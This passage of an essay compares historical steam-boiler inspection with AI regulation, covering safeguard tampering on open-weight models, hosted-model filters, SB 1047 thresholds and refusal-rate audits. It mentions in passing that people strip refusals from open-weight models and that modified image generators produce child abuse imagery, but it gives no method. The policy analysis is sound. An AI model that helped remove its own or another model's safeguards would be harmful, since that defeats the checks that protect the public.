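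A hosted model can leave better evidence than a boiler, because the developer's records may show the request, the answer and the filter settings. A company that runs its own model may have similar records if it chose to keep them. When an anonymous individual runs the model, investigators often have only the output.

Even when investigators identify the model, they may not know whom to blame. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass between many people in several countries. One person may remove a model's refusals, another may compress the modified model, and a third may build it into an application, and perhaps none of them knows the person who misuses it.

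### Output or harm

Most of the uses that 10a Labs found seem intended to get output rather than to hurt anyone. General chatbots made up 37% of the applications and document processing 16%. But a quarter of the applications were explicitly malicious, and a small group with bad intentions can cause most of the harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people disable a safeguard. 990 of them want convenience, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm by accident. The other ten intend serious harm, and each has a 20% chance of succeeding. On average, the first group would cause about one serious harm and the second group two. A penalty that deterred all 990 and none of the ten would reduce tampering by 99% but serious harm by only about a third.

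Some models produce output that is itself harmful. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The history of boiler regulation offers little guidance on users who want the harmful result.

### Sawmills and threshing engines

The closest historical match to an individual running an altered model at home is a small boiler in a remote place that inspectors rarely reached. In Hartford's figures for 1880, published in Scientific American, sawing, planing and woodworking mills accounted for 47 of the 170 American explosions, more than any other group. Another 13 involved portable engines, threshing machines, hoists, piledrivers and cotton gins, which were counted as one group.

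These figures are shares, and Hartford did not say how many boilers each trade had, so we can't tell from them whether a sawmill's boiler was more dangerous than a brewery's. Fressoz, however, partly blames remote sawmills for the high American explosion rate.

The Government of British Columbia's *Third Annual Report of the Chief Inspector of Machinery* (1905) shows how hard it was to inspect such places. In 1904 the province's inspectors travelled 24,905 miles to complete 1,102 inspections, or about 23 miles per inspection. They did not reach 806 of the 1,908 boilers they knew about. Some of these were idle, and 197 had never been inspected.

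An online forum thread, *The Locomotive Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection 1890* (2019), describes one such first inspection in a passage that the poster attributes to British Columbia's 1904 report. A family with little experience of steam ran a sawmill with a second-hand boiler rated at 70 psi. The safety valve leaked and the family needed more steam, so they loaded the lever with extra weights, a railway buffer spring and a bent crowbar. A 15-year-old girl ran the engine. When the pressure reached 130 psi, which she treated as the danger point, she let in more water and lifted the weights with a pole. The boiler had been running for about five months when the inspector arrived.

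The family resembles a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals because they get in the way. The family members wanted output, had made up their own safety limit, and had nobody more knowledgeable there to correct them.

Most small mills may not have been like this. The province's inspectors found 14 overloaded valves in 1904, or 1.3 per 100 inspections. In one district, which consisted mainly of portable sawmills and threshing machines, the inspector listed none in 258 inspections. At the provincial rate, he would have found about three. But he still had about 100 boilers to visit, and their owners may have been less careful.

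No boiler exploded in British Columbia that year. At the American rate for 1882–92, 1,908 boilers would have had about four explosions. One year is weak evidence, but it suggests that a government can achieve a good record without inspecting every boiler. The province's chief inspector also thought that plants his staff had visited before were in much better condition than they had been.

The inspectors had little power over people outside the licensing system. In one case, an inexperienced man fitted a stop valve between a boiler and its safety valve. He had no certificate to revoke, so the department could only ask his employer to dismiss him. An AI developer has the same difficulty with someone who runs downloaded weights, because there is no account to close.

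The comparison fails in two ways. The sawmill family risked their own lives, and their boiler could hurt only people nearby. A boiler was also a large object that somebody had to build, sell and transport, so inspectors could examine many boilers when they were new, including 86 in 1904. The nearest equivalent for AI is to check models on the sites where people download them, which is more practical than checking them in people's homes.

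### Lindsey's lessons from the steamboat acts

In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, law student Keith Lindsey is more hopeful about the record of boiler regulation. He argues that rules for a new technology succeed only if they draw on technical expertise, have central oversight and can adapt as the technology changes.

Lindsey draws much of his evidence from the steamboat acts, which moved from vague rules in 1838 to specific ones in 1852 and a national inspection service in 1871. That service could also limit the number of passengers, and he concludes that AI law has to cover how people use a model as well as how developers build it.

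He suggests two modern examples to follow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors have offices inside nuclear plants but report to independent regional administrators. The Food and Drug Administration takes advice from outside experts under strict rules on conflicts of interest.

His example of a rule that could not adapt is California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047. From 2027, officials could have changed the bill's computing threshold but not its $100 million cost threshold. As computing grew cheaper, increasingly powerful models would have fallen below the cost threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used about 3% of the bill's computing threshold, yet on one benchmark it outscored leading models from a few months earlier.

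His proposals suit hosted models best, because a few developers run the most capable ones and an inspector with an office at each company could check the filters without warning. The proposals would also help with companies that run open-weight models, provided the law required those companies to register.

The evidence for central oversight is weaker than the evidence for specific rules. In Langlois and colleagues' figures, the explosion rate fell sharply after 1852, well before the national service existed. Lindsey relies instead on the *Sultana* disaster and on the fact that steamboat law needed no further overhaul after 1871. He also concedes in a footnote that the 1838 act may have succeeded, since its title promised only "better" security.

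Another footnote is about the problem of the anonymous individual. Nathan Calvin, who advised on the California bill, argued that no regulation can reach small, specialised models, however dangerous they are. Lindsey asks whether it then makes sense to regulate the larger models for safety, but doesn't answer.

British Columbia's boiler law left out the smallest boilers, and one of them exploded, but inspecting the larger ones was still worthwhile because they held far more energy. This argument for regulating by size is weaker for AI because size is a poorer guide to what a model can do, as DeepSeek R1 showed.

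### Objections and replies

Historical examples can be chosen to suit an argument. Lindsey himself gives a counter-example, Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865. It required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and it limited speeds to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament had traction engines of up to 14 tons in mind, but until 1896 the rules also applied to the one-ton cars that came later. Critics say Britain lost its early lead in the motor industry because of the act, though Lindsey does not try to prove this.

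Comparing past regulations means looking at how the rules worked as well as how they turned out. The Red Flag Act failed because it applied numerical limits set for one kind of vehicle to another. That is a good argument against permanent computing thresholds, but not against checking whether a company has switched off its filters.

AI also changes much faster than boilers did. According to Fressoz, Britain held its first parliamentary inquiry into boiler explosions in 1817 but did not regulate factory boilers until 1902. A government that took as long to regulate AI would be writing rules for models no longer in use.

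France regulated high-pressure boilers in 1823, while it still had very few. Fressoz explains that Britain already had thousands, so applying a new standard to old boilers would have been impractical, and exempting them would have been unfair to owners who bought new ones. Governments face a problem like Britain's with open-weight models that are already public, because nobody can recall them. They are closer to France's position with models that developers haven't released yet.

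Critics can also point out that a boiler inspector had a number to check, whereas a model only tends to refuse harmful requests. An AI inspector can still check whether a filter is running, and can send the model a few hundred harmful requests and compare its refusal rate with the original model's. This test would easily reveal an uncensored model, but it would be less reliable for a model that had lost only a few refusals on one narrow subject.

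The hardest objection to answer is that boiler-style rules work worst on the most dangerous people. Companies with addresses and reputations would bear the cost of inspection, while a criminal with a laptop would ignore it. Still, inspection can reach careless companies, which can also do serious harm, and safeguards on hosted models can force criminals to use less capable ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, so this advantage for defenders is temporary. It helps mainly if they use those months to prepare, for example by using the stronger models to find and repair software flaws before criminals can look for them with similar tools.
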